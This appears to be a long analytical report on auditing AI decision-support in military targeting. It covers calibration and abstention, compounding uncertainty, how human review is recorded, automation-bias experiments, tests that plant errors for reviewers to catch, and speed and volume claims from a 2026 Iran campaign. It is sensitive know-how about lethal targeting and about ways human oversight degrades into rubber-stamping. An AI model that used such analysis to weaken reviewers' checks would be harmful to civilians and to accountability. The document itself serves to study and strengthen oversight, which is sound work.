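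The guarantee holds because a new picture drawn in the same way as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all are ranked by misfit, lowest first. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label. In general, with n established cases and an accepted error rate α, the cut-off is the misfit whose place in the ranking of those cases is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

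This assumption, called exchangeability, is that reordering the cases does not change their joint distribution (*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that the sets can become uninformative. A set such as "truck, bus, tank or ambulance" may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty but gives an analyst little help.

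The assumption may not hold in war, because an enemy who learns what the detector recognises will change how vehicles look. Even a change in the mix of objects can break the guarantee, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed by resampling its test images. The guarantee also doesn't cover each class separately, so sets that include the right answer 90% of the time overall could still omit "ambulance" for half the ambulances. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, a method that keeps adjusting the cut-off restored the overall guarantee but made the sets much less informative. The method also needs a steady supply of correct answers, which are seldom available in combat.

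### Abstention and recorded thresholds

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. In the illustration of 1,000 detections, accepting all of them produces 300 errors. Accepting only the 600 with a stated confidence of 0.9 reduces the errors to 120, but sends the other 400 detections, 220 of them correct, to an analyst. The threshold affects both the error rate and the analysts' workload, so a unit short of analysts will be tempted to lower it.

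Chandrasekaran trained a model to give "to be determined" as a separate answer, using pairs of statements in which one neither supports nor contradicts the other. For example, a manager's approval of one project does not establish that she approved them all. The model was right in 83% of 44,597 test cases, with an expected calibration error of 0.034 on separate validation data. When it also withheld the 10% of answers it was least sure of, its combined score for precision and recall on the rest rose from 0.83 to 0.86.

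Training a model to abstain doesn't ensure that it will. The model answered yes or no in about a fifth of the cases that called for "to be determined". The test used short general texts, and Chandrasekaran recommends new validation and calibration checks for every new domain.

The threshold is separate from the model, so staff can change it without retraining. Each change should leave a record of who made it, when and why. With Lavender's scores and a dated history of its thresholds, an auditor could count how many people each reported change added.

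### Uncertainty through a chain of steps

A calibrated score applies only to the question the model answered. Suppose a detector is 95% sure that an object is a truck. If it is a truck, there is an 80% chance that the enemy's forces are using it, and if they are, a 90% chance that they will still be using it when the weapon arrives. The chance that all three are true is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.68

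The last two figures must come from other evidence, and a screen that shows only "95%" omits them. Even 68% is not the probability that the target is lawful, because the law has its own rule for doubt about civilian status and also limits harm to people nearby.

Errors accumulate in a similar way when a language model has to link documents. Sánchez's questions each needed two to five linked look-ups, as counted in the test. When the folder also contained irrelevant papers, the six models correctly answered 92–100% of the questions with two look-ups, but 38–71% of those with five.

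Agreement between reports can create false confidence. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that a building is a barracks at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Three reports then arrive, each four times as likely to appear if the building is a barracks as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 4 three times, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If all three repeat one old survey, they count only once, and the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. The survey's age may justify an even lower figure. An auditor would trace each report to its origin and date before accepting the combined figure.

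Agreement among several models is not independent confirmation either. The six models in Sánchez's test came from different companies, but they tended to fail on the same questions. How strongly they did so depended heavily on the grading. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by most of the models under the original grading, and 14% under a provisional correction.

### Whether legal judgement can be a number

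The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Critics of quantified targeting argue that no calculation can determine whether harm is excessive. Lives, homes and a town's water supply can't be measured in the same unit as military advantage, and the advantage of destroying the same bridge can change within a day. The legal test is therefore what a reasonable commander would conclude in the circumstances.

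The critics also argue that numbers change the judgement they are meant to inform. In Vietnam, American forces scored hamlets on enemy presence and government control, but subjective inputs and manipulated data made the scores unreliable. Later, the United States required commanders to get higher approval for strikes whose expected civilian deaths exceeded a cut-off. Formally, the cut-off decided only who had to approve a strike, but a commander might come to see any number of deaths below it as permitted.

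Commanders already depend on uncertain facts, such as how many people are in a building at night. Leaving out numbers makes estimates of these facts harder to check without making them any less uncertain. If staff repeatedly predict two deaths and later investigations find six, reviewers can see the error, but they might not if staff had written only "low risk to civilians". American doctrine allows numerical estimates of collateral damage but forbids deciding on numbers alone.

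The reply is convincing for facts that someone can later establish, but not for judgments about whether harm is "excessive". Nobody could draw a reliability diagram for a model that rates a strike "85% proportionate", because there is no independently established answer to score it against. Developers could train the model on the votes of military lawyers, and its 85% might then be a well-calibrated forecast of how they would vote, but the commander would still have to decide whether the harm was excessive.

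## Recording and testing human review

Because a person has to make the final judgement, an auditor needs evidence of what that person did. A log may contain only "approved, A-22, 09:32", which shows that someone using A-22's account approved the item at that time. An analyst who spent an hour with the source documents would leave the same entry as one who clicked without looking. An auditor who counts approvals can tell whether a unit followed its procedure, but not whether the procedure catches mistakes.

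Sometimes there is no record of whether AI was used. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* recounts that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that led to civilian deaths, it replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence systems misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode during some of that war's friendly-fire incidents. In this mode the system identifies and ranks threats, but a person has to order the engagement. An operator confirmed an engagement against an object the system had misidentified, so a log would have shown human approval.

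The Army had given Patriot operators little reason to doubt the system. Its 2002 guidance made fully automatic engagement the default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted of "rote drills" and gave too little practice in judgement. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed the system's performance in 2005, attributed the incidents to a series of human and machine failures and faulted the displays, software and protocols.

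Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace some of the operators' trust to Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. The inflated wartime figures on its performance may therefore have weakened the human check 12 years later.

The crew of USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they acted against correct data from their own system. The Navy had trained its crews to make these decisions themselves, but that didn't prevent the error. Horowitz (2026) describes how overconfident users stop looking for errors and how, at other times, a "trust gap" opens between users and a technology that has improved. An auditor should therefore count both the wrong outputs that reviewers accept and the correct ones they reject.

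### The hearing of 16 September 2026

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, none representing the armed forces or a contractor. They came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

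The hearing's record includes a joint statement on AI in warfare dated 15 June 2026. This is probably the statement described in JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), in which more than 200 groups and advocates warned that a "human in the loop" risks "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) makes the related legal argument that such systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter under the law.

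The military says people always make the final decision. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the Pentagon has said it is not looking to eliminate human oversight of attacks. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Stanley (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the Maven team builds tools that "amplify human judgment".

The military and its critics could both be right, because a person could make the final decision on every strike and still approve nearly everything the software proposes, including its mistakes. The military is describing who decides, while its critics doubt that this person has the time and information to overrule the software. Official wording does little to settle this. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that a memorandum by President Trump calls for "rigorous oversight" of military AI without specifying who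 would conduct it or what it would look like.

Evidence of how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations would be more useful, but little exists. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in a neighbouring field, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible practice. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test with a sample of ten, in which experts accepted deceptive reports on cyber threats as genuine at the same rate as authentic ones.

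### What a review record holds

The invented nomination N-417 linked to R-417, a record of the reviewer's actions. The table shows that record with illustrative entries.

| Field | Entry in R-417 | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Analyst A-22, personal login | Whether one identifiable person made the decision |
| Authority | May send nominations to the board; may not approve strikes | Whether this person was entitled to make it |
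| Training | Course on detector 2.9, November 2029 | Whether the training covers the version in use, 3.2 |
| Display | One still from clip V-88 with five boxes, no confidence figures; full summary | What the reviewer could have noticed |
| Sources opened | Document 2, for 14 seconds; no other document; clip not played | Whether the reviewer looked beyond the model's output |
| Time | 09:29:40 to 09:32:05, with no activity for 70 seconds | Whether the checks claimed were possible |
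| Reason given | "Consistent with depot" | Whether the reason refers to evidence |
| Changes | 09:31:40, deleted "suspected" | Whether the evidence supports the new wording |
| Decision | Approved at 09:32:05, with a fingerprint of the approved text | Which version the approval covers |
| Dissent | Analyst A-31, 10:12: "Function last checked in 2028. Need new imagery." No reply | Whether anyone raised the problem, and who answered |

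With this record, an auditor can separate the reviewer's failings from the platform's. The on-screen summary gave the date of its evidence, so A-22 could have noticed how old the evidence was. But the summary left out the report about the bus company, which A-22 could have found only by opening the full file.

The platform should record which sources a reviewer opened, without relying on the reviewer's memory. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does this in an experiment where an AI model checks financial summaries that may contain one planted error. The reviewer can see the original accounts only by requesting one line at a time, and the server counts the requests. Nine requests cover every line, so a reviewer that made two cannot have checked everything. A person may open a document without reading it, so a record of opened documents is better evidence of what a human reviewer skipped than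 of what they checked.

The display matters because users who can't explain how a system reached its output may follow it blindly, but a long explanation may leave them no time to consider it. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a panel at which Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher, described this trade-off. He suggested showing several courses of action with the advantages and drawbacks of each, so that users can compare them. At the same panel, Neil Davison of the ICRC called for cross-checking so that users do not rely only on the machine.

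The time field can be misleading. An experienced analyst may need only three seconds to see that a box contains a haystack, and a window may stay open for ten minutes while its user is on the phone. Logged times would still help settle factual disputes, such as whether Lavender's reviewers had only seconds per target.

A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would make two of these fields especially important. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026) would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force that involves an AI-enabled system. Commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If the reviewer of N-417 had ticked a box marked "second source checked",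 the list of opened documents would contradict it.

### Experiments on automation bias

A review record covers one decision. Experiments can show how people tend to behave when software advises them, particularly whether they show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, a preprint of a study published in 2024) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden.

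In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Among those advised by AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People who got all five practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

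People also changed their answers more often when the adviser's description led them to believe it had been extensively tested, although the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. A contractor's claims about a targeting model could therefore change how closely reviewers check it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may help.

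These two rates are hard to interpret because changing an answer is sometimes correct. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians, at 52%, had done little better than guessing. Suppose half of all advice is correct, and an ideal participant changes an answer only when it is wrong and the advice is right. This participant would change about 12% of answers (0.23 × 0.5) with the cadets' practice accuracy and 24% (0.48 × 0.5) with the civilians'. The observed rates are close to these, so the gap between the groups could largely reflect skill at recognising aircraft. The calculation is rough because the timed rounds were harder than the practice.

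An auditor would learn more from whether each change made the answer right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn measured this among participants who had done poorly during practice. When the adviser was an AI, the share of their consequential changes that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

The cadet study is closer to military practice than a survey of the public, but its participants were cadets answering an online survey for a little course credit, not officers in a war. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became much more common in that time. Kahn and colleagues call their findings limited.

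They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this holds for targeting, a more accurate model could make reviewers worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether review works is to give reviewers some recommendations that are known to be wrong. Testers take recommendations with established answers, introduce errors into some of them, and mix these with correct ones without telling reviewers which are which. They then measure the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject.

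Suppose reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted errors and reject 9 of 180 correct items. Their catch rate is 40% and their false-rejection rate is 5%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 real recommendations, assuming 10% of them are wrong.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Approved | 60 | 855 | 915 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sixty errors pass, and 60 of the 915 approved items, or about 6.6%, are wrong. Without any review, 10% would be wrong. The reviewers do help, but more than half of the items they reject are correct. In general, if e is the model's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate, then

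share of approved items that are wrong = e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

If c equals f, this reduces to e, so reviewers who reject the same share of good and bad items do not change the error rate, however many they reject.

Twenty planted errors are too few to estimate reviewers' catch rate precisely. With 8 caught, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%, so reviewers might miss between 40 and 80 of the 100 real errors. If they caught 80 of 200 planted errors, the range for the catch rate would narrow to about 33–47%.

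The invented rates are fairly close to those in a real test outside the military. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, reviewers would approve 866 of the 1,000 recommendations, and 56 of those approved (about 6.5%) would be wrong.

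The experts did not always act on the errors they noticed. *EduPanel* counted an error as "caught" when the experts said they disagreed with it. But they changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases where the AI was correct. An auditor of a targeting unit should therefore score the final decision on each planted item, and separately count any doubts reviewers expressed before it.

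The choice of errors affects the result. Those in *Counting the Bandages* included figures from the wrong period, another company's figures and transposed digits. A targeting test could include an outdated survey, a document about the building next door and a coordinate with two digits swapped. It should also include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information from a paper. People may miss different things, but nothing on the page would alert them to a missing document either.

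Litvak did not measure false positives and points out that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The same uncertainty would affect a military test. Testers could reduce it by copying errors from past investigations, and should avoid planting so many that reviewers become unusually alert.

The worst outcome of testing reviewers with planted errors would be a strike based on one of them. Testers could avoid this by using copies of closed cases on a system with no connection to the candidate list, but reviewers would then probably realise they were being tested and try harder. Mixing planted errors into the live queue would be more realistic but would depend on someone removing every one in time. For lethal decisions, the separate system seems better, with its catch rate treated as an optimistic estimate.

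### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Armed forces may cite how often reviewers agree with a model because the figure is easy to extract from a log. The table compares two hypothetical units that each approve 98% of 1,000 recommendations.

| | Good model, careful reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 20 | 4 |
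| Correct ones rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Approved | 980 | 980 |
| Wrong among those approved | 0 | 196 |

The second unit's reviewers reject 2% of items regardless of quality, so one in five of the items they approve is wrong. An auditor who saw only the agreement rate could not tell the units apart. A test with 20 planted errors would quickly reveal the difference, because the first unit's reviewers would catch nearly all of them and the second unit's would probably catch one at most.

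Changes in the agreement rate are just as ambiguous. If agreement falls from 98% to 90% after a software update, the model may have become worse or the reviewers may have become more careful.

Units could get better evidence by using the design of the aircraft experiment. For a random sample of items, reviewers would record their own judgement before seeing the model's output, then record their final decision after seeing it. Once someone has established what each object was, an auditor can count how often reviewers changed a wrong judgement to a right one, and how often they did the reverse. Reviewers would do some of the work twice, so this method suits a sample better than the whole queue.

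### Whether detailed logging does more harm than good

A unit in combat may have little time for record-keeping. The platform can record the display, the opened sources and the times automatically, so reviewers would mainly spend time typing their reasons. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 decisions would take more than eight hours. Asking for them after a randomly chosen tenth of decisions would take 50 minutes. Asking only after rejections would make approval the easier choice. For decisions made during an attack, reviewers could give their reasons after it ends, and the record would show when they did so.

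Careful review may take far more time than logging it. A study of policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), argues that to find an error in a general-purpose model's analysis, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out. If so, an organisation can get the full time savings of automation only by relaxing oversight. The argument applies better to a summary of a target file than to a box drawn around a truck in an image, which an analyst can check at a glance. Checking a few of the summary's cited statements is still quicker than reading the whole file, but it won't reveal what the summary left out.

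The other objection is that people who know they are being watched write records to protect themselves. Analysts might open every document for only a second, paste in the same reason each time, or reject borderline items because nobody gets blamed for a strike that didn't happen. They might also keep their doubts out of the record if a written dissent could later be used against a colleague. These risks grow if commanders use the logs to rank individuals by speed or diligence.

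Armed forces could limit routine use of the logs to assessing units and reserve individual records for investigations. They can't promise that a record will never count against anyone, since an inquiry into civilian deaths would need it, so reviewers will still write some entries to protect themselves. Tests with planted errors are harder to fake. A reviewer can make a time log look good by leaving a window open, but has to tell planted errors from correct items to catch most of the former and still approve most of the latter.

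## Separating speed and volume from accuracy and from the model's contribution

Armed forces seldom publish error rates or the results of tests with planted errors. What they publish about AI in targeting is mostly how many targets they hit and how fast. Those figures help in planning a campaign, but an auditor has to work out what each one measures before concluding anything about the model.

### What the speed and volume claims measure

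The best-known figure from the Iran campaign comes from Pentagon officials, who said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (The Washington Times, 2026). It counts every place hit, whether or not the target was correct, and doesn't separate targets that a model found from those that staff had chosen years earlier.

CSIS calls a thousand targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day, for which CSIS gives no source. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says that every US combatant command uses Maven and that it supports operations against Iran. Such wide use doesn't show how many of the thousand targets depended on Maven.

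The "fivefold" claim has two versions, one about speed and one about capacity. In Manson's book, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026), also drawing on Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. "Process" could mean that the software displayed a candidate or that a person finished checking it. If GZERO's figures are right, Maven could have handled roughly the first day's number of targets without Claude.

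Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. In the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment speaks of more than 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance" in about 38 days. The Arms Control Association reports the White House figure as more than 13,000 targets struck. One target can take several strikes, and a count of targets doesn't show which of them involved AI.

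Another well-known claim comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. Probasco reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. She does not say how performance was measured, because the paper is about how the corps built the software and omits details of its use. The exercises progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a real war. Her team also saw several company engineers working beside the soldiers, and it is unclear whether the 20 include them.

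The corps did pay some attention to accuracy. Its operators switched off algorithms when they noticed them getting worse. Army leaders' next goal was 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. If the cell still had 20 people, each making separate decisions at the same time, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

### More targets at the same error rate

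None of these claims includes an error rate. Feldstein says he doesn't know the rate for Iran, and that the military has either classified it or not worked it out. Without an error rate, nobody can calculate how many wrong targets a faster system produces. If a force strikes N targets with an error rate of e, the expected number of wrong targets is N × e. The rates in this table are illustrative.

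| Targets a day | Error rate | Wrong targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

If volume rises tenfold, the error rate must fall tenfold to keep the number of wrong targets the same. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% would be a large improvement for any model, but with ten times the volume in the table, it still leaves twice as many wrong targets a day as before. Proving the lower error rates is also hard because it takes hundreds or thousands of checked cases without an error.

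A defender of fast targeting could argue that targets per day is the wrong measure, and this is correct as long as the target list doesn't grow. If 5% of a list of 1,000 targets are wrong, the force hits 50 wrong places whether it takes one day or ten, and a shorter war might spare lives.

The published totals can't show whether it grew in Iran. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 targets in the first 29 days, or about 380 a day. The White House total for 38 days implies roughly 220 a day over the next nine days. The pace fell well below that of the first day. This would fit a force working through a prepared list, but munitions shortages or a change of plan could have caused the same decline.

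Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who directed Project Maven, told the same Council on Foreign Relations panel that about two weeks into every US conflict, people start calling for more targets. He questioned the value of boasting about a thousand targets a day when ten might be enough, if they were the right ten. Targets found under this pressure may have a higher error rate than the original list, especially if the unit lowers a threshold to find them, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender.

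### How much time each target gets

Feldstein estimates that a thousand strikes in a day leave about 70 seconds for each decision if people take them one after another. The exact figure is 86 seconds, and it depends on the assumption of a single queue. With R reviewers who each work H hours, N targets and k separate checks per target, the average time for a check is

R × H / (N × k)

For 1,000 targets, this gives very different results depending on invented staffing levels.

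| Reviewers | Working time of each | Checks per target | Time for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 24 hours in total | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 12 hours | 1 | 3.6 minutes |
| 50 | 12 hours | 2 | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 60 days of 8 hours | 2 | 12 hours |

The last row may be closest to the truth for many of the first day's targets. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against that set of targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The volume of strikes therefore doesn't prove that anyone hurried, but the checks could still have been inadequate despite the long preparation, since a building that someone examined for 12 hours three years ago may have changed hands since.

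Targets that appear during the fighting get much less time. Shanahan says they can go from nomination to approval in less than ten minutes. A force that spends 12 hours on each of 900 planned targets and four minutes on each of 100 new ones averages almost 11 hours per target, which hides the cases most likely to go wrong. An auditor should ask for separate times for planned and new targets, and for the date each planned target was last checked.

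### Whether speed leaves more time for checking

The best argument for faster software is that it saves time on work other than checking. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven from day to day, says that before such tools people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Speed can also directly improve accuracy, because a missile launcher's position five minutes ago is a better guide to where it is now than its position an hour ago.

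Whether checking improves depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Suppose an analyst spends 100 minutes on a target, divided in Cukor's proportions, and software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to 7.

| Targets in 100 minutes | Gathering, per target | Checking, per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without the software | 97 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 | 7 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 13 minutes |
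| 10 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |

With five targets, the analyst produces more and checks each one for longer, but with ten, the extra targets use up all the time saved. The software can't give a commander both a tenfold rise in output and more careful checking unless the unit adds staff.

The same reasoning casts some doubt on the Scarlet Dragon comparison. If 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did as much as 60 people working on it full-time. Twenty people whose software did all the gathering would still have only a third as much time for analysis. The calculation is rough because Cukor was speaking loosely and not about that cell. But it suggests that some of the saving came from doing less analysis, unless the software did part of it.

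Shanahan used to say that AI would give analysts time back to review targets. He told the panel he is no longer sure, because the pressure to do more has become so intense, and he worries about rubber-stamping. GZERO Media reports that Manson also says the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding, but neither Shanahan nor Manson gives measurements.

The armed forces could settle this with data they probably have or could easily collect. Review records like R-417 would show how many minutes reviewers spent checking each target before and after a new tool arrived. Tests with planted errors, run at several workloads, would show whether that time helped reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers caught 60% of planted errors at 20 targets a shift but only 30% at 200, the extra volume would have halved the protection that review gives.

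### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published some speed and validity figures together from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these sprints, software teams build planning tools in about two weeks, and military staff use them in simulated battles. A larger experiment in 2026, called MASH, combined tools for the first three tasks.

| Experiment | Task | Speed | Validity of machine plans | Validity of human plans |
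|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable | Decision time fell sevenfold with the tools | Errors "on par" with humans | No figure |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | "On par" with humans; 70% in one case | No figure |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce full courses of action | Up to 90% faster; humans took about 19 minutes | 97% for the best tool | 48% |
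| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks | One officer reported five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure | No figure |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how battle managers in DASH 1 worked through a scenario without the tools, then through similar scenarios with them. Part of the sevenfold gain could therefore have come from practice. Having half of them start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as the humans. The number of valid solutions can rise while the share that are valid falls, for example if a team goes from 30 valid plans out of 40 to 90 out of 180.

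According to the DASH 2 figures, the machines were 400 times faster per plan than the humans, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general on the programme as saying that not all the plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so a person still had to check every plan. If each check took five minutes, a machine plan would take about five minutes in total, compared with 5.3 minutes for a human plan. Almost all of the speed advantage therefore depends on the real checking time, which nobody has published.

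Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, of which about 90 would be invalid at a 70% validity rate. No commander would read them all, so the validity of the three or four that the software ranks highest matters more than the average. The article also reports that changing one algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, which shows how much a single design choice can affect the result.

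DASH 3 has the strongest result for the machines. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, against 48% for the humans. The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, for people trained mostly in air operations. They also put the participants under stress and gave them about 20 pages of new material, which some later misremembered. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out, and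 Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The 97% is also the best of several scores, and the best score tends to overstate how good the tool is. If seven tools each produced valid plans 90% of the time and were tested on 30 plans each, the chance that at least one would get 29 or 30 right, a score of 97% or more, is about 76%. The published accounts don't give the number of plans, so outsiders can't tell how much luck contributed. The gap between 97% and 48% is probably too wide for luck alone, but the comparison would be fairer with experienced staff working on familiar problems.

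Later experiments have added little evidence about validity. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports a "remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of plans in the second week of MASH but gives no numbers. The officer in the table compared his team's speed with its speed a week earlier, when it had less practice. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* says that software in the latest DASH experiment measured each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools, but gives no results for speed or validity.

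### What the model changed

Even reliable figures for speed and accuracy would not show the model's causal contribution, which is how the decision differed from what it would have been without the model's output. The usual starting point for assessing this is the but-for test. A model's output is a but-for cause of a strike if the strike would not have happened without that output.

The but-for test gives odd results when there are several sufficient causes. Suppose a model and an informant both report a weapons depot, and the commander would have struck on either report alone. Removing just one report would not have prevented the strike, so neither is a but-for cause. Legal theorists deal with such cases by asking whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The model's report passes because it was sufficient when combined with the commander's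 willingness to strike on a single report, and that willingness alone was not. An auditor can call the model's report a contributory cause and record that the strike did not depend on it.

People might also have chosen the same target without the model but struck it differently. The model might have moved the strike on a depot from day five to day one, before the families next door had left, or suggested a larger bomb. An auditor should therefore ask whether the model changed the timing, the weapon or the target's place on the list, as well as whether the target would have been hit anyway.

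The table uses invented figures to show how this works for a whole campaign. In this example, a force chose 1,000 targets with a model, and the same staff would have chosen 700 in a parallel selection without it.

| | Targets | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen either way | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| Chosen only with the model | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| Chosen only without the model | 100 | 5 | 5% |

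The force would strike 50 wrong targets out of 1,000 with the model and 23 out of 700 without it. The model added 32 wrong targets and prevented 5, a net increase of 27. A critic who blamed it for all 50 would overstate its effect, because people would have chosen 18 of those anyway. A spokesperson could correctly say that humans had approved all 50, but that would not show how many more wrong targets were struck because of the model.

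A model can also contribute by failing to give a warning. The audit then compares it with a model that did give one. Whether this comparison is fair depends on the role statement. It is fair for a tool that was supposed to check for civilian use, but not for one that only planned fuel stops.

### Designs that measure contribution

No one can observe the same decision with and without the model, so auditors have to compare groups of decisions. The most reliable way is a randomised exercise, in which testers prepare cases with established answers and decide by lot which teams get the model. If there are enough teams, differences in practice and talent should even out between the groups. Shanahan wants the military to compare human performance, machine performance and the two combined, which would add a group in which the model works alone.

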